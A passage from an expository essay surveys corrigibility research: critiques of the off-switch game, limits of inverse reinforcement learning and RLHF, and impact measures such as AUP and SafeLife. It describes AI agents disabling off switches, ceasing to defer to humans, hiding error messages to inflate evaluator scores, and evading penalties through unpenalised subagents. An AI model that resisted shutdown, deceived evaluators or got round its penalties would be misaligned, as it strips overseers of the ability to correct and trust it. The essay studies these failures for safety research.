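Carey's more general point is that people want a shutdown button "in the event that all other assurances failed", and a mistake in the prior or the reward function is an obvious way for that to happen. The proof, however, covers robots whose designers avoided such mistakes. Carey argues that designers can't solve this by giving the robot a prior broad enough to include every possible mistake, because nobody can do Bayesian calculations over all possible worlds and values, and the shortcuts designers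 would have to use could contain mistakes of their own.

The mistake is also hard to detect from inside the system. In 2017, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if the model predicts badly. Carey imagined a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. The human always orders the better action, the robot's predictions appear perfect to it, and after the trial it performs the worse action forever.

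He concluded that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally a small module that engineers can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior and reward function are badly wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so his objection was to relying on uncertainty alone.

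### A robot that has finished learning

MIRI's objection to assistance games is the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with an argument a human might make to an uncertain AI, that it should let us shut it down because we know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the AI usually has a better option, which is to observe people until it has learned what they know and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned this, a human pressing the off switch gives it no new information.

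In the worked example, this happens after only two observations. With a human who errs 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it considers +4 more than 18 times as likely as −8. It starts with odds of 3 to 1. An observation that is three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second such observation raises them to 27 to 1, so the robot bypasses the human.

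If the robot has interpreted its observations correctly, this does the human no harm. At 27 to 1, the action is worth slightly more without the human's fallible veto (3.57) than with it (3.44). Some defenders of assistance games therefore accept the objection, since they see no point in an AI deferring to people whose wishes it already knows better than they can express them.

But a robot that misreads its observations can become just as certain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but certain about the paperclips, just as the AI in the 2015 example was certain about internal satisfaction.

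The problem is dangerous only when combined with misspecification, which Carey's problem also involves. The added point is that the robot's uncertainty is temporary. A safety measure that depends on uncertainty will weaken as the AI learns, so a mistake that did no harm at the start could do harm later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of this. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and decide alone.

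### Relaxing the other assumptions

Several later papers change something other than the prior. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) runs the game for 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. If the human rejects the first action and tells the robot to shut off, the robot learns that this action is bad. But the other action might still be good in the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot stays on to ask about it. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because the robot can again treat "shut off" as meaning that nothing else is worth trying.

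Their other changes are harder to undo. Because the robot knows that people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions, it has more reason to ignore people when the decision is about a long plan. It could ask only about small steps, but then a household robot would ask permission before picking up each mug or touching a couch cushion. If answering takes the human any effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

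Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, gave the robot information that the human lacks. Russell, who had co-written the original paper, was one of them. In their main example an AI writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

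| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the human answers as before, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. So even a perfectly rational human can be better off with an AI that sometimes bypasses the switch. Giving the human more information can make the AI bypass it more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but stops asking about one type of code if the human knows the full number.

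In both papers the robot stops deferring because, by the payoffs in the game, this is better for the human. Freedman and Gleave defend this behaviour on that basis, noting that their disobedient robots mostly pause and ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that made the human reach for the switch. Garber and colleagues explain why one might still worry. The payoffs may not represent everything the human cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximize them could be doing harm, which is again a problem of misspecification.

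Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes the connection directly. An assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, since nine times in ten she will approve a booking worth 45 on average. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth

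$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. People lie about what they want more often than that, and sometimes they deceive themselves about it. For any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if sufficiently confident.

Rob is behaving sensibly if his prior is sensible. But the point of the off-switch game was that nobody can write down a correct reward function, and Neth suspects that a correct prior over human preferences is equally hard to write down. Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the original paper treated as nearly the same. At an error rate of 2%, Rob avoids being bound by Alice's answer, but he would lose nothing by hearing it, because he could book the hotel whatever she said.

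Neth also doubts whether AI agents will always want to learn. The proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. But exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update badly can rationally turn down free information. Theorists must therefore choose between strong assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy and weak ones from which they can prove very little.

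### The defenders' replies

In 2020, Rohin Shah and co-authors defended assistance games on broader grounds. Garber and colleagues summarise the argument as a comparison with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers first train a model of what people like and then train the AI to score well on it. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so the AI can ask questions when the answers matter to what it is doing, and people can teach it as it works. This is a good reason to prefer assistance games for questions that the AI's prior leaves open, but it does not help in the paperclip case, where the AI has no question to ask.

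Another reply is that critics set the standard too high, since nobody can remove every error from a model of human behaviour. A commenter under Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly how the human errs, and that the trouble comes from errors in the robot's model. One of the two agreed that this was a severe problem and favoured systems that can tolerate such errors, perhaps by also staying uncertain about the model of the human, or by giving up the Bayesian approach. Carey's verified module similarly aims to tolerate errors.

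In 2026 there was a much bolder attempt. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including the version with private information. His robot doesn't need to be uncertain about anything. Its reward is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. With weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in that order, and task rewards no larger than $B$, one of the requirements is

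$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

Deferring is then worth more to the robot than anything it could gain by acting alone. A sign error in the task reward, like the one in Carey's example, would not change this ranking, so the robot would still wait for permission in the case where the original theorem's guarantee failed. The design also comes close to Carey's wish that shutdown depend on a few correct parts rather than on everything the programmers wrote.

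Those few parts do have to be correct. Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned rewards cause only a small probability of failure, proportional to the largest error. But if the sign error is in the deference reward, his bound on that probability rises above 1 and no longer rules anything out. The 2015 condition about building obedient successors holds because he defines the action of starting a new agent so that the new agent inherits the robot's rewards. A large part of the original worry was whether a real AI would build its successors that way.

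An older objection to rewards of this kind comes from Soares and colleagues, who rejected penalties for deception because such penalties encourage an agent with a wrong goal to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness reward depends only on whether each statement is true, and he relies on the side-effects reward to catch true but misleading ones. He doesn't offer the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models.

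### How far the critique applies

If the hard feature is a mistake in how an AI learns its goal, the off-switch game does leave it out. This was a known omission, unlike that of packet lengths from the SSH proof. Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors had described the feature a year earlier, in a 2015 paper. "The Off-Switch Game" cites that paper and lists misspecification among the things it does not cover. The game also leaves out other parts of the danger described in 2015, since its robot cannot lie about the action it proposes and builds no successors.

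The game keeps more of the difficulty than its critics sometimes allow, though. If the human is reliable, its theorem requires only that the robot give some probability to being wrong in the way that matters. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, as the robot with 0.99 in place of 0.75 shows. If the human is unreliable, the robot must also not be too confident.

The critique is also correct that the solution fails when the omitted feature is restored, and Carey's sign error is enough to show this. The failures with repeated rounds, costly answers and private information support the critique less, because in those models the human does better when the robot doesn't always defer. Those failures become dangerous only if the robot is also wrong about what the human wants.

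The off-switch game did give an exact answer, for one kind of machine, to a question people had argued over informally: whether a goal-directed machine must resist shutdown. In 2015 the best proposal was an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, and even that agent had reasons to tamper with the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found agents that strictly prefer to keep the off switch, solely because the person holding it knows something they don't. The game's assumptions were explicit enough that Carey could break the result by changing a single sign.

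## Preference learning: why choices do not reveal values on their own

The robot in the off-switch game needs a prior over what the human wants, and the usual proposal is for it to learn this by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalizes this proposal by looking for the reward function that a person's recorded behaviour appears to maximize. Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", described the problem in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

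Suppose an observer watches the commuter from the first section. The observer knows the travel times but not how the commuter feels about cycling, so let the 30-minute ride count as $30+d$ minutes, where $d$ is positive if the commuter dislikes it. When there is a crowd at the stop, the bus takes 35 minutes on average and the commuter cycles, so $d$ is less than 5. Without a crowd, the bus takes about 21.4 minutes and the commuter chooses it, so $d$ is more than −8.6. If the commuter never makes a mistake, watching more mornings of this kind won't narrow the range between −8.6 and 5.

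Real people are less consistent, and IRL researchers often assume that their mistakes follow a rule called Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. If cycling is better by $\Delta$ minutes, then

$$P(\text{cycle})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. If the commuter cycles on 73% of crowded mornings and 15% of quiet ones, the only solution is a $\beta$ of about 0.2 and a $d$ of about 0. The mistakes have made the problem easier. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the same for comparisons in general: flawless choices reveal only which option is better, while Boltzmann mistakes also reveal by how much.

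The observer got an exact answer only by assuming how the commuter's mistakes work.

### Cake every day

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes all their biases. The observer is given the person's complete policy $\pi$, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a planner and a reward function such that $p(R)=\pi$.

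Take a woman who eats cake every day. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for eating cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | +1 | Does whatever has the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | Does whatever has the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Eats cake, whatever the reward |

An AI meant to help a woman who regularly buys cake should bring her cake if she loves it and hide it if she hates it. Observing more of her choices does not tell the AI which is true. If the price doubles and she still buys cake, she may love it enough to pay more, she may be anti-rational and buying it because it is now even worse for her, or she may be buying it out of habit. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational person would give whichever answer served her worst.

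Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be chosen freely. An AI that can't tell which reward function is right can do badly. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which says that for every policy the AI could follow, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose an AI must either bring someone cake or hide it, without knowing whether they love or hate cake. Bringing it is worth +1 to a cake lover and −1 to a cake hater, and hiding it is worth the reverse. If the AI guesses wrong, it gets −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, its average loss is 1 in either case, and no policy has a better worst case.

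The cake-hater is a silly explanation, and scientists normally get rid of silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
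2. A programmer can build all three cake explanations from that program with a few extra lines, such as "the reward is 1 for doing what the program does and 0 otherwise".
3. All three are therefore nearly as short as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner turns any explanation that fits into another one that fits, at the cost of a few more characters.

The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, like reversing a sign or picking the largest number, are short to write. Under that assumption, favoring simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

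Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the correct explanation is much longer than the silly ones, but they argue for this and have not proved it. Their main evidence is the amount of detail the correct explanation would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Even people who think hard about rationality disagree over which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when they hear the other side.

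This part of the argument may prove too much. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and by the same reasoning a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would be nearly as short as any other explanation. Physicists still trust simplicity. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour computes it from her real wants and biases, the correct explanation is also among the short ones. But the explanation with both signs reversed would be only slightly longer. Although both predict the same behaviour, an AI that acts on the reward function would pursue opposite goals depending on which one it used.

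Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They compare this result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

Looking inside a person's head might help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from how confident he looks that he will. Both explanations fit the same action but involve different algorithms in her head. Reading the algorithm requires knowing what its parts stand for, which is also a hard problem.

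### What the data can settle

Skalse and his co-authors worked out what remains ambiguous about a person's reward function when the observer assumes a correct model of human behaviour and has unlimited data, with a finite number of situations. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, as long as the environment stays the same.

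Problems arise when the environment changes. Suppose a drinks machine has one button and dispenses coffee or tea, each half the time. Watching someone use it reveals at most what a press is worth to them on average, say 1. Coffee could be worth 2 and tea 0, or coffee −98 and tea 100. If the office then buys a machine that dispenses only tea, the observer cannot tell whether to press the button for them. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, the learned reward could be practically anything. The proof requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome, such as which drink comes out. Data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity, but it would not help with the cake-hater.

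Real people don't match the model exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how far a person's behaviour can depart from it before the observer infers a reward with the wrong best policies. An observer who assumes perfect choices has no margin for error, but one who assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate any pattern of mistakes as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Someone who wants to give up cake but eats it on most days could use help, but she doesn't meet this condition.

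A mistake about the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future, can badly mislead either observer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they call very large. In 2022 they had thought that a slight error would presumably lead to a similar reward function.

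For example, suppose the learned reward function gives a reward of 98 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. An observer who believes that the person discounts by a factor of 0.98 per step values the penalty at 98. Each visit then has a total value of zero, so any behaviour is consistent with this reward function. If the correct factor is 0.99, the penalty is worth 99, and an AI that plans with that factor loses 1 on every visit. If the reward and penalty were both a million times larger, the AI would go to great lengths to avoid a room that the person doesn't mind at all.

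Theorems like this describe what the data fail to rule out, which may be much worse than what a learning algorithm would normally infer. Few algorithms would produce a room that charges a hundred million. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed reward functions might remove such cases, but this requires knowing that the true reward function is among those allowed, which is another assumption about what people want.

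Another of their theorems shows that for Boltzmann rationality and every other continuous model of behaviour, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a nearly opposite reward function. This is less alarming than it looks, because the distance measure does not reflect how much is at stake. In the simplest case, someone chooses tea 50.1% of the time and the observer records 49.9%. The inferred preference is backwards, which is a near-total failure by this measure, even though this person barely cares which drink they get.

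How one measures a "small error" also matters. If the true reward function has tiny values, reversing every sign changes each value only slightly but reverses the ranking of all policies. A small average error can also mislead. Suppose developers test a learned reward function on 1,000 possible answers to a question. It gives 999 answers their correct scores, all at most 1, but gives +5 to a harmful answer whose true score is −5. The average error is only 0.01, yet an AI trained to maximize this reward gives the harmful answer every time. Nayebi's guarantee depends instead on the largest error, which here is 10.

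### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers build a model of what people like mostly by asking evaluators which of two outputs is better, rather than by observing people's daily lives. The standard assumption is again that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational. If they are, and they see everything that happened, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy.

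*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that evaluators see everything. In its main example, an AI agent tries to install software and the installation fails. The agent can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it where nobody will see it. An evaluator who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent hid one or never tried to install anything.

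Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and doing nothing is worth 0. An evaluator who sees the error message scores the attempt at −5. If the message is hidden, an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure scores it at −1. Training therefore favours hiding the message even without any plan to deceive, although the installation has failed either way.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for unlimited comparisons, assuming that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If the policy that RLHF rates highest is not actually the best, it makes its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), gives up some real performance to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both. An overjustifying policy might, for example, produce needlessly long logs to prove it did the work.

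Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works perfectly if developers know exactly what evaluators believe about the hidden parts. In other cases, several reward functions still fit all the comparisons, and choosing the wrong one can do unlimited harm.

### A hidden difficulty and a convenient assumption

Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that the rule by which an AI learns its goal may itself be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that such a rule must include a judgement about which behaviour is a mistake, and that this judgement cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, however much is observed. Their result counts against the streetlight critique, because formalizing the problem exposed a difficulty that is easy to miss when learning what people want is described informally as a matter of collecting enough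 data. It is also an exception to Yudkowsky's warning sign that a paper was too easy to write, since Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of their basic result trivial.

Researchers in the field found these difficulties themselves. Russell had promoted learning from behaviour for over two decades before he helped to prove where it fails, as a co-author of both the 2022 paper on ambiguous rewards and the one on evaluators with partial information.

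A critic can reply that the theorems changed little. In 2022, five years after Armstrong and Mindermann's paper first appeared, Skalse and Abate wrote that the standard models of behaviour were well known to be wrong in most applications, but that few researchers had studied the consequences. Researchers had done more to build better models, some by adding specific human biases and others by learning the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still calls its analysis a first step. Lang and colleagues report that RLHF typically assumes Boltzmann rationality, which they say is false in practice, and that developers have used RLHF or its variants on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

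Lang and colleagues also assume that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, but they have a good reason. They expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad, so a failure that occurs even under this assumption is a stronger warning. A convenient assumption is much more suspect in a proof that something is safe.

Much of the newer theory in the previous section passes this test. Two 2025 papers, one by Garber and colleagues and one by Neth, use simple models of humans only to show that an AI may bypass the off switch. Nayebi's 2026 guarantee, by contrast, is a positive result. If his robot learned its rewards from behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observing more behaviour could not show how large the errors in those rewards are.

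Whether developers need to know what people value depends on how they plan to use the learned reward. A company that wants a chatbot to write replies people like may not need to know what those people value. Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that someone who uses IRL to imitate an expert doesn't need to know the expert's real intentions. The assumption that choices reveal values becomes dangerous if developers treat the learned reward as what people want and let a capable AI pursue it in situations nobody evaluated.

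## Impact measures: from limiting catastrophe to penalising side effects

Because it is so hard to be sure that an AI has learned what people want, some researchers have tried to make AI safer without that assurance. An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes its surroundings or its own abilities. They hope that a powerful AI with a flawed goal would do little harm if it changed little.

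Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with goals that are harmless in a weak AI. A powerful AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a woman's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Designers could add "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, but the list of prohibitions would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an AI that maximizes

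$$U=u-\mu R$$

where $u$ is the ordinary goal, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They put a limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no amount of success could pay for an enormous impact.

To define $R$, they compared the world in which the AI is on with one in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. Every action changes something, so they had to separate important changes from the rest. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. They want this to count as low impact because nobody could have predicted it.

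One of their measures, called twenty billion questions, uses a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is a full set of answers, then

$$R=\max_V\,\bigl|P(V\mid\text{AI on})-P(V\mid\text{AI off})\bigr|$$

Armstrong and Levinstein admitted that an AI that already controlled the world could set all these facts to whatever values it liked. They hoped to catch it earlier, because it could hardly gain that much power without disturbing some of them. They were therefore writing about an AI that could look for ways around its own penalty.

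### From paperclips to vases

In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, described a similar problem in more ordinary machines. An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain. In the usual example, a robot crosses a room with a vase in its path. Breaking the vase is a side effect, because the robot could have gone around it.

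On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who worked on such penalties, connected the vase to the original worry. If an AI turns the earth into paperclips, she said, that is also a side effect of its goal. A method that protects vases even though the reward doesn't mention them might therefore protect the earth too.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the options that an agent destroys. Let $N$ be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

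$$\text{Reach}(x,y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N}\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, only permanent losses count. If it is smaller, a vase that the agent could mend with some effort also counts as a partial loss. Relative reachability compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $z$ in the set of possible states $S$:

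$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s',z)-\text{Reach}(s,z),\,0\bigr)$$

An older method penalizes an agent only for making the baseline hard to reach. It penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one, because either makes the baseline permanently unreachable. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases. With $\gamma$ at 1, breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which that vase is intact, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two rules out three quarters, for a penalty of 0.75. But each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001.

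Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looked at the goals an agent could achieve in place of the states it could reach. Their agent has one main reward function $R$ and several auxiliary ones, which nobody asks it to maximize. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes any change in how well it could do on them. In its simplest form, with $n$ auxiliary functions, the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

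$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could still earn from auxiliary function $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the only auxiliary function rewards having an intact vase. Breaking the vase on the way across the room earns a reward of 1.0 but lowers the attainable auxiliary value from 0.9 to 0. Taking a detour around the vase earns 0.9 and leaves that value unchanged.

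| Penalty weight | Breaking the vase | Taking the detour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.0-0.5\times0.9=0.55$ | 0.9 | The vase survives |
| 0.1 | $1.0-0.1\times0.9=0.91$ | 0.9 | The vase breaks |

The agent's choice changes at a weight of 1/9, or about 0.11, but this threshold depends on the length of the detour as well as on the vase. If the detour earned only 0.5, the agent would break the vase even at a weight of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues consider this trade-off useful, because an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs. It also means that a large enough reward can outweigh any given damage, which Armstrong and Levinstein had tried to prevent by limiting $u$.

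In the vase example, the designer knew what to protect. Turner and colleagues found that random auxiliary functions also work. They reasoned that broken equipment or spilled paint interferes with many goals for a factory, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. The designers can then fix the reward function after a mistake, before the agent has done anything irreversible.

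### Three versions of doing nothing

Both measures compare the agent's world with a baseline, and each choice of baseline can give the agent a new reason to misbehave.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one of the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, every future in which the sushi still exists is ruled out, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

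Under the inaction baseline, the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But if the agent is rewarded for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt, the saved vase is a lasting departure from the baseline, where it broke. The agent can collect its reward and then return to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

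The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. Once the agent has saved the vase, the next baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to break it. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which compare what would happen if the agent took or skipped the action and then did nothing for many steps.

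Rollouts have a separate problem when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent driving the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "keep following the road" as the baseline, but they found it hard to define such a default for every task. Krakovna later said on AXRP that "doing nothing" usually has a clear meaning in a toy environment but not in the real world.

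### Tests in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of penalty and baseline for 10,000 episodes each. They scored the results from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the ideal behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no incentive to interfere with the sushi and usually left it alone. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, so the penalty caused the harm. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. In another world, the shortest path to the goal involved pushing a box into a corner, from which the agent could never retrieve it. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1.

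Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best against the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who could score an AI's behaviour this way in the real world would have little need for an impact measure.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with 30 random auxiliary functions in five grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch, but behaved well in the two worlds that test for offsetting and interference. The full version of AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the tests for offsetting and the off switch. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass too if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

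AUP penalizes gains as well as losses so that the agent has less reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown improves its prospects on almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues also point out that their agent can accept shutdown without a correct model of human rewards. They contrast this with the original assistance game, citing Carey's paper on the sign error.

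A simpler version of AUP, which learned by trial and error, failed the off-switch test because of the delay before shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-0.996)=250$. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth $0.996\times250=249$. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. The version that passed used nine-step rollouts computed from a perfect model of its world.

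### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a harder test of side effects. It is a game with billions of possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid, creates or destroys cells, and can disturb delicate patterns just by coming near them. Ordinary agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

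Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They could not use dozens of random reward functions, because the agent would have needed far too long to learn how to achieve each of them. Their procedure was as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
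2. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and the agent spent a million steps learning how much of it was attainable from each position.
3. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and nothing in its reward mentioned the green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. This is how AUP compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

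| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

AUP did this without being told what to protect, which is impressive. But a much cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the four tasks, though it also earned less reward. In a world where nothing moves by itself, that penalty measures almost the same thing as the side-effect score. In the task where new cells appear at random, the penalty was useless, and the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

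Some of the results puzzled Turner and colleagues. In the grid worlds, using more auxiliary functions had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife one function worked well and four or eight worked poorly. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. Most of these tests used the same environments the agents had trained in, though AUP still did better than no penalty in a separate experiment that used a new environment for every episode.

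A 61% cut in side effects is a good result for a warehouse robot, where a broken shelf can be replaced. It is little evidence that the penalty would prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Turner and colleagues themselves warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

The critique's second premise, that the formalization leaves out the hard feature, is largely correct about these experiments. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried about an agent that understands its penalty and looks for a way around it, and no agent in the experiments could do that. The definitions leave out less, because the formula for AUP is not restricted to vases or weak agents, and the whole approach assumes that the reward function may be wrong, which the off-switch game did not. Theorists could therefore also ask what a powerful agent would do under the formula.

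### A second agent

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to start this line of research, found a way for an agent to get around the penalty. A grid-world agent that can only move or stand still cannot build anything, but a more capable one might build another agent. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines what happens if the second agent shares the first one's goal but has no penalty of its own.

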